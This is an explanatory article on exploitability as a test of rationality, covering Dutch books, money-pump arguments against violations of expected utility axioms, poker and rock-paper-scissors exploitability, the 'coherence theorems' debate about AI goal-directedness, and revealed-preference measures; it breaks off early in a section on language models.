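# Exploitability by adversaries as a test of rationality in AI agents

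## What it means for an agent to be exploitable

An agent is exploitable if an adversary who knows how it decides can reliably take value from it. The agent can be a person, a firm, a poker program or a language model that negotiates purchases for a company, as long as it has a settled way of deciding that someone could study to predict its actions, or at least how likely each one is. For example, a collector is exploitable if they will always pay a dollar to swap a red stamp for a blue one, and another dollar to swap it back.

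Philosophers began to use exploitability as a test of rational belief in the 1920s and of rational preference in the 1950s. Computer scientists later began to calculate it as a number for game-playing programs, and machine-learning researchers now train one AI system to beat another to find the other's weaknesses. The test is attractive partly because it doesn't assume anything about what the agent ought to want. A collector who spends a whole salary on stamps passes, as long as nobody can get the money without handing over stamps. Gustafsson (2022) likewise argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that an agent that doesn't care about having more money is not irrational to give it away.

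### The parts of the test

Anyone who runs the test has to specify the agent, the adversaries, their moves and the measure of loss. The agent's way of deciding stays fixed during the test, so an agent that changes its preferences partway through counts as a new agent. The adversary class is the set of adversaries that the test allows, defined by what they know, how much computing they can do and which moves they may make. The moves might be offers to swap goods, bets at the agent's own odds, or the legal moves of a game.

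The hardest part of defining exploitability is deciding what the exploiter may know. A bookmaker who has already heard the result of a race can take money from anybody, and the loss is no evidence that the customer reasoned badly. Gustafsson therefore bars the exploiter from using any knowledge of what will happen that the agent lacks, and requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance. The philosopher Briggs proposed a different condition in 2010, under which the exploiter may know more, provided that the exploiter behaves as the agent expects. In research on games, the adversary knows the agent's complete strategy, including the probability of each move, but can't see its hidden cards or predict the outcomes of its random choices.

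A loss can be guaranteed, meaning that it occurs however the uncertain events turn out, or it can be a loss on average. A roulette player loses on average but may still come out ahead. The simplest examples of guaranteed losses involve bets. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1, and is usually taken to be the price in dollars that the agent would pay for a bet that returns \$1 if the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes an agent with a credence of 0.51 in a claim and also 0.51 in its negation. A bookmaker sells the agent a one-dollar bet on each for a total of \$1.02. Exactly one of the bets must win, so the agent collects \$1 and loses two cents whether or not the claim is true.

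Let L(a, ω) be the agent's loss when the adversary follows plan a and the chance outcome is ω. For losses on average, exploitability is the largest average of L(a, ω) over all permitted plans a. For guaranteed losses, each plan's guaranteed loss is the smallest value of L(a, ω) over every possible ω, and exploitability is the largest guaranteed loss over all permitted plans. A smallest value never exceeds an average, so an agent open to a guaranteed loss is also open to a loss on average of at least that size, but an agent can be open to a loss on average without being open to a guaranteed one.

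Either quantity can give a yes-or-no answer (is it above zero?) or a score. Philosophers have mostly wanted the yes-or-no answer, because they consider one possible sure loss enough to show that a set of beliefs or preferences is irrational. A score gives more information but needs a unit. An agent that loses two cents on one pair of bets will lose two thousand dollars if the bookmaker can repeat the trick a hundred thousand times, so the total alone means little. The usual scores therefore measure the loss per round, per hand or per dollar staked.

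### Rock-paper-scissors, worked in full

In rock paper scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. If the winner of each round takes one point from the loser and a draw scores nothing, the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player gains exactly what the other loses. A strategy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in every situation the player can tell apart. This game has only one such situation, so a strategy is just three probabilities.

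If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points per round. Always playing rock would earn 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and always playing scissors 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Mixing the three can't earn more than 0.25, because a mixture earns a weighted average of these figures. Always playing paper is therefore the best response, the strategy that earns the most against this player, and the player's exploitability is 0.25 points per round.

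The same calculation works for any player. If the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors are r, p and s, an opponent earns on average r − s by always playing paper, s − p by always playing rock and p − r by always playing scissors. These three amounts add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive and the player is exploitable. They are all zero only when r = p = s, so playing each move a third of the time is the only strategy that no opponent can beat on average.

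None of these losses is guaranteed. The opponent who always plays paper still loses one round in four, and could lose a hundred in a row. But after a hundred rounds that opponent is 25 points ahead on average and has about a one in a thousand chance of being behind, which is reliable enough for most purposes.

The result also depends on the adversary class, so a claim that an agent is unexploitable is incomplete unless it specifies the adversaries. If the opponent can play only rock, they make nothing from the rock-heavy player, who would then count as unexploitable. An opponent who sees each throw a moment early wins a full point every round against any player, including one who plays the even mixture.

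*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018), a paper on poker programs, gives the standard definition of a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also secures the best average result that a player can be sure of against any opponent, which is why exploitability is a sensible measure there. In rock-paper-scissors, that result is zero. An equilibrium strategy does not give this guarantee in games with three players or games where the players' interests partly coincide.

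Their own example changes the stakes so that any round in which someone plays scissors counts double. The equilibrium is then 40 per cent rock, 40 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors. A player who still plays each move a third of the time now loses an average of a third of a point per round to an opponent who always plays rock, because the opponent wins two points in a third of the rounds and loses one point in another third. The same mixture was safe in the ordinary game, but here it is a worse strategy than the rock-heavy player's was in the ordinary game.

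Brown and colleagues point out that in this game every strategy, however bad, breaks even on average against an opponent who sticks to the equilibrium mixture. In the ordinary game, the rock-heavy player could play against the even mixture for a year and finish about level, with no sign of a weakness. Match results against a strong, balanced opponent are therefore very weak evidence about exploitability, and measuring it requires searching for the best response. The even mixture is safe against every opponent, but it doesn't maximize winnings against a weak one. It breaks even against the rock-heavy player, while always playing paper would win an average of a quarter of a point per round.

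### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

Outside of games, which have scores, an agent's losses have to be measured by its own preferences. An agent prefers X to Y if it ranks X above Y when comparing the two, and is indifferent if it ranks them equally. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition, so an agent can have a preference between two options it has never compared, much as a calculator can add two numbers without having stored their sum. The options include lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. A sure thing is a lottery with a single outcome.

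Expected utility theory says that a rational agent's preferences fit a certain pattern. There is some function u that gives each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent ranks lottery X at least as high as lottery Y exactly when

Σ p(o in X) · u(o) ≥ Σ p(o in Y) · u(o),

where each sum runs over the possible outcomes o and p is the probability of that outcome in the lottery. The theory leaves the numbers themselves to the agent's tastes. For lotteries with finitely many outcomes, four axioms together entail it, and *Money-Pump Arguments* offers an everyday violation of each.

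Completeness requires that for any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. Someone who has no preference between an apple and an orange, but doesn't consider them equally good, violates it. The practical sign of such a gap is that a small improvement to one option doesn't create a preference. For example, the person still has no preference when a penny is added to the apple.

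Transitivity requires that an agent who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z. A coffee drinker who cares only about taste can violate this requirement. If they can't tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, they are indifferent between the cups in each pair, but they may still be able to tell one lump from three and prefer the sweeter cup.

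Independence requires that if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery that gives X with probability p and otherwise some third outcome Z to one that gives Y with probability p and otherwise Z. Many people would take \$1 million for certain over a one-in-two chance of \$3 million, but would take a one-in-three chance of \$3 million over a two-in-three chance of \$1 million. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing mixed into both, so under independence the preference should not flip. No utility function can reproduce both choices. Set the utility of nothing at 0, of \$1 million at 1 and of \$3 million at v. The first choice requires 1 > v/2, so v must be below 2, but the second requires v/3 > 2/3, so v must be above 2.

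Continuity requires that no outcome be infinitely better or worse than another. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z, with X likely enough but short of certain, must beat Y, and some other gamble between them must be worse than Y. A person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but who would refuse any risk of death whatever for the second bar, violates the axiom. (Anyone who has crossed a road to buy a second candy bar has probably satisfied it.)

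Gustafsson argues that an adversary can drain the resources of an agent that violates any of the first three axioms, and that nearly the same is true for continuity. This is a strong claim, because many sensible people have the preferences in the apple-and-orange and million-dollar cases.

### Where the idea came from

The argument began with a passing remark about betting in the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". Ramsey observed that a cunning bettor could make money for certain from anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports considerable debate about what exactly he meant to prove by this. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made the idea central in *La prévision* (1937). In his approach, a person's degrees of belief are coherent when no set of bets at the odds they imply would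 guarantee that person a loss.

The version for preferences came later. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, describe a Mr. S. who can have a full professorship at \$5,000, an associate professorship at \$5,500 or an assistant professorship at \$6,000. Mr. S. prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, since the prestige outweighs a small difference in pay, but prefers assistant to full, since by then the difference in pay is large. The department head, who knows these preferences, charges him \$25 to move from assistant to associate and another \$25 to move up to full professor. Since Mr. S. prefers assistant to full, the head then offers to make him an assistant professor again for a further payment.

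Davidson and colleagues credited the story to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, and it may not have been meant as a proof of exploitability. Their main complaint was that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally, because whichever job he takes, there is another he prefers. Gustafsson reads the department head as an illustration of that regret, and traces the name "money pump" to a later work by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips (1965). Davidson and colleagues were also less demanding about completeness than later writers. They doubted that it makes sense to ask whether the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*, and applied the completeness axiom only within sets of things the agent can compare.

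Four families of tests now use this idea, and two of them need introducing. Logical induction, a 2016 theory about assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, replaces the bookmaker with computer programs, called traders, that bet against the reasoner's prices day after day. In the board game Go, researchers have trained programs called adversarial policies solely to beat one particular opponent, called the victim.

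| Test | What is attacked | By whom | What counts as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money pumps | Preferences among options and lotteries | A trader who knows the preferences but has no inside knowledge of events | Paying for something that the agent could have kept for free |
| Dutch books and logical induction's traders | Credences, read as prices for bets | A bettor who knows the prices; in logical induction, any trader program that runs efficiently | A net loss on the bets whatever happens; in logical induction, trader's gains that can grow without limit while its risk stays bounded |
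| Poker exploitability | A complete strategy for the game | The best response, which knows the strategy but not the hidden cards | Average loss per hand, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) |
| Adversarial policies in Go | One trained program | A program trained against that victim | Lost games, as a share of games played |

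## Money pumps: trades that drain an agent with inconsistent preferences

An agent can end up with circular preferences more easily than it might seem. Gustafsson mentions a person who judges options on three criteria and prefers whichever option wins on at least two. Suppose a buyer compares laptops A, B and C this way. From best to worst, they rank A, B, C for speed; C, A, B for battery life; and B, C, A for weight. The buyer prefers A to B because it is faster and runs longer, B to C because it is faster and lighter, and C to A because it runs longer and is lighter.

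The buyer owns A and would pay \$10 for the preferred laptop in any of these pairs, no matter how many times they have already paid. A trader offers C for A and \$10, and the buyer accepts. The trader then offers B for C and \$10, then A for B and \$10. The buyer accepts both and ends up with the laptop they started with and \$30 less. Since nothing else has changed, the trader can repeat the cycle, and a hundred rounds bring in \$3,000.

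The money pump works only if the buyer will pay something for a preferred laptop. Gustafsson assumes that a small enough fee doesn't cancel a strict preference. If even one cent would be too much, the trader can charge a small chance of losing a cent.

### An agent that looks ahead

The buyer in this story treats each offer as if it were the last. A buyer who knows in advance which offers are coming can use backward induction, which means predicting the last decision first and using that prediction to make the decision before it.

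The basic pump is a decision tree with three decisions in a row. At each one the buyer either accepts a swap and moves on to the next offer, or refuses and ends the dealing. There are four ways through:

| Swaps accepted | What the buyer ends up with |
|---|---|
| None | A |
| A for C | C, less \$10 |
| A for C, then C for B | B, less \$20 |
| A for C, C for B, then B for A | A, less \$30 |

A buyer who reached the last offer would accept it, because they prefer A less \$30 to B less \$20. Accepting the trader's earlier offer of B for C would therefore leave them with A less \$30. They prefer C less \$10, so they would refuse that offer. The opening offer is then a choice between C less \$10 and A, and the buyer accepts it. They pay only once, for a laptop they prefer to their old one.

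Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, recalls arguing in 1995 that foresight protects an agent in this way. He later found a pump that works even on an agent with foresight. The trader now makes an offer in each of three rounds, and if the buyer refuses, the trader repeats the offer in the next round. The tree therefore has eight paths instead of four, but the final holding still depends only on how many swaps the buyer accepts, so the table above still gives the results.

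In the last round the buyer accepts whatever swap is offered, because it always gets them a laptop they prefer by more than the fee. In the second round, if the buyer has already made one swap, accepting will lead to A less \$30 and refusing will lead to B less \$20, so they accept. If they have made none, accepting will lead to B less \$20 and refusing will lead to C less \$10, so they also accept. In the first round the buyer can foresee these later choices. Accepting leads to three swaps and A less \$30, while refusing leads to two swaps and B less \$20, so the buyer accepts and knowingly pays \$30 to end up with their own laptop.

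The weakness of backward induction is that the buyer has to predict that they would choose sensibly even at points in the tree they could reach only by a blunder, and someone who has just blundered has less reason to expect that. Gustafsson avoids the problem with a pump that he and Rabinowicz devised, in which accepting any offer ends the trading. The buyer starts with A, and the trader first offers to go away for \$10. If the buyer refuses, the trader offers to swap B for A at no charge, and if the buyer refuses that too, C for A at no charge. At the last offer the buyer would take C. Knowing this, they would take B when offered it, since they prefer B to C. They therefore pay the trader \$10 not to make the two free offers, since they prefer A less \$10 to B.

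The argument no longer relies on a buyer who has already made a mistake. Suppose the buyer could refuse both the \$10 deal and laptop B without making a mistake. They would still be rational when offered C and would take it, so refusing B would have been a mistake after all. A rational buyer who was offered B would therefore accept it. But then refusing to pay the \$10 was a mistake, because they prefer A less \$10 to B. With a longer series of offers, Gustafsson gets the buyer to pay more than \$1 million at the outset, provided that the preferences remain circular when all three options become slightly cheaper or more expensive together.

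Rabinowicz also describes a reverse money pump. The trader offers to pay the buyer \$10 for each swap to an item the buyer likes less, first A for B, then B for C, then C for A. A buyer who reasons backward refuses the first swap and so misses the chance to end up with both A and \$30.

Concluding that an agent is irrational because it pays requires more assumptions. The main one is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. Gustafsson also assumes that only what can still happen should matter to a choice, so an option the agent has given up is as irrelevant as money already spent. He calls this decision-tree separability, and it is the assumption critics most need to deny. Finally, he holds that rationality can't depend on luck, so preferences that would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational in every situation,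 even if no trader ever turns up. This argument suits philosophy better than engineering, and Gustafsson says he isn't trying to show that circular preferences are likely to do harm.

### Completeness

Circular preferences are only one way to violate expected utility theory. Another is to have what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap. For example, someone might have no preference between an apple and an orange, even with a penny added to the apple. Their preferences form no circle for a trader to exploit.

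In the obvious pump, the person starts with the apple. The trader offers the orange for it, then offers the apple back for the orange and one cent. The person doesn't prefer the apple to the orange, or the orange to the apple less a cent, so their preferences allow both swaps without requiring either. If they make both, they have paid a cent for an apple they already had. But they may stop after the first, in which case the trader has only exchanged an orange for an apple. Gustafsson accepts that this is a poor way to make money.

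He instead uses it to derive a rule of caution. If the person makes both swaps, he argues, at least one must have been a mistake. It can't have been the second, because by then the free apple was gone and they had no preference between what remained, so it must have been the first. A choice can't become irrational because of what someone does afterwards, so giving up the apple was a mistake even if they then keep the orange. A rational agent therefore keeps the apple. Each step is open to dispute, especially the assumption that an irrational series of choices by someone with rational beliefs and preferences must contain an irrational choice.

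The cautious agent escapes the two-swap pump, but Gustafsson has another one for it. The agent holds the apple and faces up to four offers, in this order:

1. Keep the apple and pay one cent.
2. Keep the apple and pay two cents.
3. Swap the apple for the orange.
4. Swap the apple for the orange and pay one cent.

Accepting any of the four offers ends the dealing, and refusing them all leaves the agent with the apple for free. At the fourth offer, the agent might choose either the orange less a cent or the apple. At the third, refusing the orange risks ending up with the orange less a cent and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the orange, so a cautious agent accepts. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between the apple less two cents and the orange, and again the agent might choose either. At the first, refusing risks ending up with the apple less two cents and can't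 lead to anything the agent prefers to the apple less one cent, so a cautious agent accepts and pays the cent.

This pump requires all the earlier assumptions, the rule of caution and one more: if a gap between two things remains when a small cost is added to one of them, it also remains when a small cost is added to the other. That seems reasonable for apples and oranges. The rule of caution is harder to accept, because the agent pays one cent only to guard against its own future picking, which could lead it to pay two.

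### Transitivity and independence

If circles and gaps are both irrational, the only violations of transitivity left are those that involve indifference. One example is the coffee drinker who can't taste a difference of one lump but prefers three lumps to one. Gustafsson turns this into a circle by attaching small prices. The drinker still prefers three lumps for two cents to one lump for free. But the drinker also prefers two lumps for one cent to three for two cents, and one lump for free to two for one cent, because in each case the taste is the same and the price is lower. These preferences are circular, so the pump for circles applies.

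The derivation assumes that any small cost breaks a tie, which is itself a piece of transitivity. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston and remain so if Boston cost a dollar. Gustafsson answers that indifference of this stubborn kind behaves exactly like a preferential gap, so the four-offer pump applies. He also gives a second derivation that doesn't use ties. Let a three-way draw decide which cup the drinker gets, and compare three gambles that assign the cups to the draws in rotated order:

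| Gamble | First draw | Second draw | Third draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| H | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| K | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

G is better than H on the first draw and no worse on the others. H is better than K on the third draw, and K is better than G on the second, again with no difference on the other draws. So anyone who prefers a gamble that is sometimes better and never worse has circular preferences: G over H, H over K, and K over G.

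The money pump for independence works on a person who prefers a sure \$1 million to a one-in-two chance of \$3 million, but reverses that preference when both prizes become less likely by the same factor. Suppose they hold a ticket that has a two-in-three chance of leading to a coin toss for \$3 million and is otherwise worthless, so overall it gives a one-in-three chance of \$3 million. A trader announces that he will offer \$1 million for the ticket if it gets as far as the coin toss. The holder knows they would accept, so the ticket now amounts to a two-in-three chance of \$1 million, which they like less than a one-in-three chance of \$3 million. The trader promises not to make the offer if they pay him \$100 now. The holder pays, and is \$100 poorer in every case than if they had refused to pay and later turned down the million.

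Armstrong (2009), in *Money pumping*, distinguishes two kinds of pump that fit these cases. A strong pump, like the one with the laptops, returns both sides to where they started, so the trader can repeat it until the agent's money runs out. A weak pump involves a lottery and, once the lottery is settled, leaves the agent with what it would have had without trading, minus a fee. The trader can use it only once per ticket, which makes violations of independence less dangerous in practice than circular preferences.

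Gustafsson's pump against the ticket holder doesn't assume completeness or transitivity. The full axiom also forbids preferring X to Y while being indifferent between the two lotteries that contain them. He needs completeness and transitivity to cover that case, along with the principle that replacing one prize in a lottery with the same prize at a lower cost improves the lottery.

He also targets the best-known preferences that conflict with independence. In the Ellsberg paradox, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather win \$100 on red than on black, but would rather win it on black or yellow than on red or yellow. In both cases they favor the bet with known odds. Suppose such a person holds a bet that begins with a coin toss. On heads they win if the ball is red or yellow, and on tails if it is black. After the toss they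 will pay a trader to exchange "red or yellow" for "black or yellow", or "black" for "red". Yet their overall chance of winning is exactly one half with or without the exchanges, whatever the mix of black and yellow. Someone who foresees this will pay a smaller fee before the toss to stop the trader from offering the exchange, even though they could have kept the original bet for free.

### Why continuity has only a near-pump

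A person who would refuse any risk of sudden death for a second candy bar violates continuity. Suppose they are about to receive two candy bars, but with a one-in-a-trillion chance of sudden death instead. They prefer one bar to this gamble. If they also prefer two bars less 50 cents to one bar, they would pay 50 cents to remove the risk. They would pay the same amount if the risk were a billion times smaller, so an adversary can collect a fixed fee for almost no reduction in risk.

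But the person gets something for the money, so this isn't a guaranteed loss. Gustafsson's original principle forbids paying for what one could have kept for free. He has to replace it with a stronger one that also forbids paying a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in the odds, and he concedes that the stronger principle may be less plausible. Someone who considers death infinitely worse than missing a candy bar could say that 50 cents is a fair price. The argument also depends on the other three axioms.

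Gustafsson describes ranking lotteries first by the chance of the worst outcome, then by the chance of the next worst, and so on. This ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but violates continuity, and no series of trades can inflict a sure loss on an agent that uses it. So even if all of Gustafsson's money pumps work, an agent can be immune to sure losses without maximizing expected utility.

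### Sticking to a plan

The laptop buyer can avoid the money pump simply by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and then doing so. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and the decision theorist Edward McClennen was its leading defender. A resolute agent follows its plan even when it would have chosen differently without one. It keeps A and pays nothing when it faces the trader who opens by asking for \$10 to go away.

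Gustafsson replies by considering why a buyer who has adopted the plan would refuse to trade A for C. If they still prefer C, they are acting against their own preference at the moment of choice, which he considers irrational. If adopting the plan made them prefer A, the money pump argument succeeds, because they had to give up their cyclic preferences to be safe. If adopting the plan made them unable to accept the trade, they have bound themselves in advance. The original decision tree didn't contain that option, and a trader could charge enough for it to make it unattractive.

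A more promising defense is that the buyer cares about keeping to plans, or about not being a dupe. "C, having broken my plan" would then be a different outcome from plain C, and the buyer could consistently prefer A to it. Gustafsson answers that it is irrational to care about such things for their own sake. Once the buyer can no longer keep the free laptop, the fact that they once could is a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this is a substantive restriction on what people may rationally want. This is awkward for him, since much of the appeal of exploitability as a test was that it didn't require judging an agent's tastes. Without the restriction, though, an agent could explain away any loss by describing its options in enough detail.

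In a milder form of resolution, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. This doesn't help the laptop buyer, who does prefer to deviate, but it would protect the person with the apple, who never has to refuse anything they prefer. Gustafsson objects that an agent with no preference between following the plan and leaving it isn't irrational to leave it. That may be true, but it isn't irrational to follow the plan either.

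### Deciding one offer at a time

Rabinowicz instead points out that all these schemes require the agent to decide about each offer separately. Faced with the persistent trader, a unified agent would make a single choice among all eight paths through the tree. It would not choose to finish with A but \$30 poorer, because another path ends with A for free. Circular preferences would make the choice harder, but not necessarily impossible. The buyer may regard A as a good choice from all three laptops while still preferring C to A when only those two are available.

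Money pumps therefore support the advice to avoid circular preferences only for an agent that is going to make its decisions piecemeal. Rabinowicz thinks the betting arguments about probability are conditional in the same way. The condition is easy to meet, because binding one's future choices is often difficult or impossible, and dealing with problems as they arise is usually simpler. He describes consistent preferences as safeguards for a disunified mind, like insurance for someone who can't rule out accidents.

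The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that the piecemeal agent does nothing wrong. When the first offer arrives, the buyer can't choose to refuse every later offer, only predict what they will do. No single choice they make is worse than another open to them at the time. Levi saw the \$30 as a tax on having circular preferences, and being liable to a tax is not irrational. Rabinowicz responded by changing the example so that the buyer could settle the whole series in advance but doesn't. Levi replied that ignoring available options is itself irrational, so the fault lies with deciding piecemeal, not with the preferences. Rabinowicz finds this too demanding, since everyone ignores countless combinations of actions in every decision.

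Levi is right that the loss comes from the agent's preferences combined with how it makes decisions. But an owner whose purchasing software keeps losing money this way will want to know how to stop it, and learning that no single purchase was irrational would help little.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defends the view that money pumps and similar arguments give a reason to expect advanced AI to be goal-directed, meaning that it consistently does whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. The reasoning usually begins with a supposed theorem that an agent is liable to end up with something worse by its own standards than it could have had, unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility. The argument then holds that capable systems will avoid such losses, so they will maximize expected utility.

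In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) examined the theorems cited for this claim and found that none of them establishes it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory exactly when they satisfy the four axioms, but their theorem is not about losses. Neither is Leonard Savage's later theorem, which derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. The theorems about betting do concern losses, but they constrain only an agent's credences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid policies that are sometimes worse and never better than another, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

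The remaining arguments are the money pumps, which depend on assumptions about how the agent plans. Thornley concentrates on completeness, because an agent with incomplete preferences can't be an expected-utility maximizer and because Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms rely on completeness. Gustafsson's pumps against circles and against the ticket holder don't rely on it, so some of his case would stand without completeness. Earlier writers tended to pass over the axiom. Armstrong, for instance, assumes it before proving his results about transitivity and independence.

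Thornley illustrates a gap with an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, even with a dollar added to either one. Suppose the agent owns the egg. A trader offers the album for the egg, and then the egg for the album and \$1. Without some further rule, the agent might accept both offers and lose a dollar. Thornley suggests the rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. Once the agent has given up the egg, it can't choose the egg less \$1, so it keeps the album. Keeping the album doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg less \$1 to the album.

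The rule also defeats Gustafsson's four-offer pump. An agent that has refused the orange can't later accept the orange less a cent, so it would keep the apple at the fourth offer. An agent that has refused to pay one cent can't later pay two. At the first offer, the agent can foresee that refusing will leave it with either the apple or the orange at no charge, so it has no reason to pay the cent.

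Thornley argues that following the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it reasons backward. Suppose the agent has turned down X, and the rule now makes it take Z although it prefers Y. The rule forbids Y only if Y is worse than X, so by transitivity Z is worse than X too. Since both remaining options were worse than X, an agent with foresight would have taken X when it could. The proof also shows why the rule doesn't protect the laptop buyer. When the trader offers A back, the buyer must choose between B less \$20 and A less \$30, and both are worse than the laptop A that the buyer gave up at the start.

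The rule breaks decision-tree separability, since it makes a present choice depend on options that are no longer available. Gustafsson would say that rational agents aren't required to follow it. But Thornley is asking what advanced AI systems will do, so he only needs to show that a system could follow the rule without making itself worse off and would be safe if it did. Thornley has the stronger argument on that question. A designer who wants a system with incomplete preferences can build in the rule without settling what rationality requires.

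Commenters on the post raised several objections, and one offered a theorem. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for moving from any state of the world to any other, and the prices on any round trip add up to no more than zero. Then if the agent would pay to go from the first state to the second and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to go from the third back to the first. Otherwise that round trip would be a pump. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences. The theorem also assumes completeness, because it gives the agent a price for every move. The two agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a real mistake or had only left out an assumption.

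Another commenter found completeness reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system without it. Others suggested a system that learns human values and inherits their gaps, and one trained to fall back on a default action whenever it meets a situation unlike its training. Both are sketches rather than descriptions of actual systems. The challenge is fair, but it concerns whether such systems will be built, whereas the missing theorem would have shown that a system with incomplete preferences can't be safe from exploitation.

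The objection that moved Thornley concerned transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it might pick C, then pay a penny to trade C for B and another to trade B for A, losing two cents. Thornley replied that an agent with foresight would anticipate these trades and pick A at the start. The commenter then added a one-penny charge for picking A. The agent would still pick A, since one penny is less than two. It therefore pays to avoid C because C comes with further offers, though it might have picked C without them. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, even though the agent never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have had.

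In the earlier reply about foresight, Thornley also suggested that it may not be reasonable to assume that advanced artificial agents will know their trades in advance. If they don't, the two-penny pump works, and there may be reason after all to expect such agents to have transitive preferences. An agent trading in an open market is much closer to this case than to Gustafsson's, in which the agent knows the whole decision tree from the start.

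The doubt is less of a problem for the defense of incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent has transitive strict preferences, faces a series of swaps it has not foreseen, and can always keep what it has. If it has followed the rule so far, what it holds is no worse than anything it has turned down. By transitivity, anything it prefers to its present holding is also no worse than those options, so the rule never stops it from taking an improvement. The agent needs to remember past offers but does not need to know future ones. A commenter suggested that such an agent would behave as if it had picked a utility function at random at the start and followed it from then on, and Thornley thought that this roughly matched a known theorem.

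### What depends on planning

If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, there is a series of swaps that returns it to where it began, even though it prefers each swap's result to what it had before. This is true however the agent plans, but whether a trader can profit from it depends on the planning. If the agent considers each offer in isolation, the basic pump is enough. If it looks ahead but makes a new decision at each offer, the trader has to keep making offers or charge at the outset. If it can commit to refusing every offer, the trader gets nothing.

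Whether an agent with incomplete preferences makes a losing series of trades depends on how it plans. It has no reason either to make or to refuse the losing swaps, and it can avoid the loss by remembering what it has turned down. A long record of trading without such losses is therefore poor evidence that an agent has the preferences of an expected-utility maximizer, since the agent may have avoided them just by remembering its earlier choices.

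## Inconsistent choices by language models, and their price

A money pump proves that an agent can lose something, but the amount depends on the fee the trader charges. Economists can measure the inconsistency itself from a record of what someone bought and at what prices. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost no more, the purchase reveals a preference for the first bundle. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out any cycle of these preferences in which at least one rejected bundle was strictly cheaper than the one bought. The economist S. N. Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases obeys GARP exactly when a single utility function that ranks more above less could explain them all.

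### Turning a pump into a number

Suppose an agent buys bundles of two goods, where (2, 1) means two units of the first and one of the second. When the first good costs \$2 a unit and the second \$1, the agent buys (2, 1) for \$5, although (1, 2) would have cost \$4. Later the prices swap, and the agent buys (1, 2) for \$5, although (2, 1) would now have cost \$4. Each purchase reveals a preference for the bundle bought over the other, so the two contradict each other.

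A trader who starts with (2, 1) in stock can take the opposite side of the agent's trades. At the first prices, the trader sells (2, 1) to the agent for \$5 and buys (1, 2) in the market for \$4. At the second prices, the trader sells (1, 2) to the agent for \$5 and buys (2, 1) in the market for \$4. The trader ends with the original stock and a \$2 profit.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, divide this profit by what the agent spent. If the agent buys bundle x_k at prices p_k, the money pump index of a circle of purchases is

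Σ p_k · (x_k − x_(k+1)) / Σ p_k · x_k,

where both sums run around the circle and the bundle after the last one is the first. In the example the index is 2/10, or 0.2. The trader is imaginary, and the agent may never meet one. But an agent that had bought each bundle at the other's prices would have had the same goods for \$8 instead of \$10.

Afriat's efficiency index is an older measure of the same thing. A purchase counts as revealing a preference only over bundles that cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent, and the index is the largest e for which the contradictions disappear. Each rejected bundle here cost 80 per cent of the one bought, so the index is 0.8 and its shortfall from 1 is again 0.2.

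The two measures can also disagree widely. Suppose the rejected bundle had cost \$4.95 at the first prices and \$1 at the second. Shrinking the budgets by just over 1 per cent removes the first revealed preference and therefore the contradiction, so Afriat's index is 0.99. But the trader would make 5 cents on one purchase and \$4 on the other, so the money pump index is 0.405. Echenique and colleagues construct three purchases that score perfectly on Afriat's index and almost as badly as possible on their money pump index.

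The money pump index also has a flaw, which Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*. A small change in a bundle's cost can make the index jump. In the last example, the index would be about 0.4 if the first rejected bundle had cost \$4.99, but zero if it had cost \$5.01, because there would be no contradiction.

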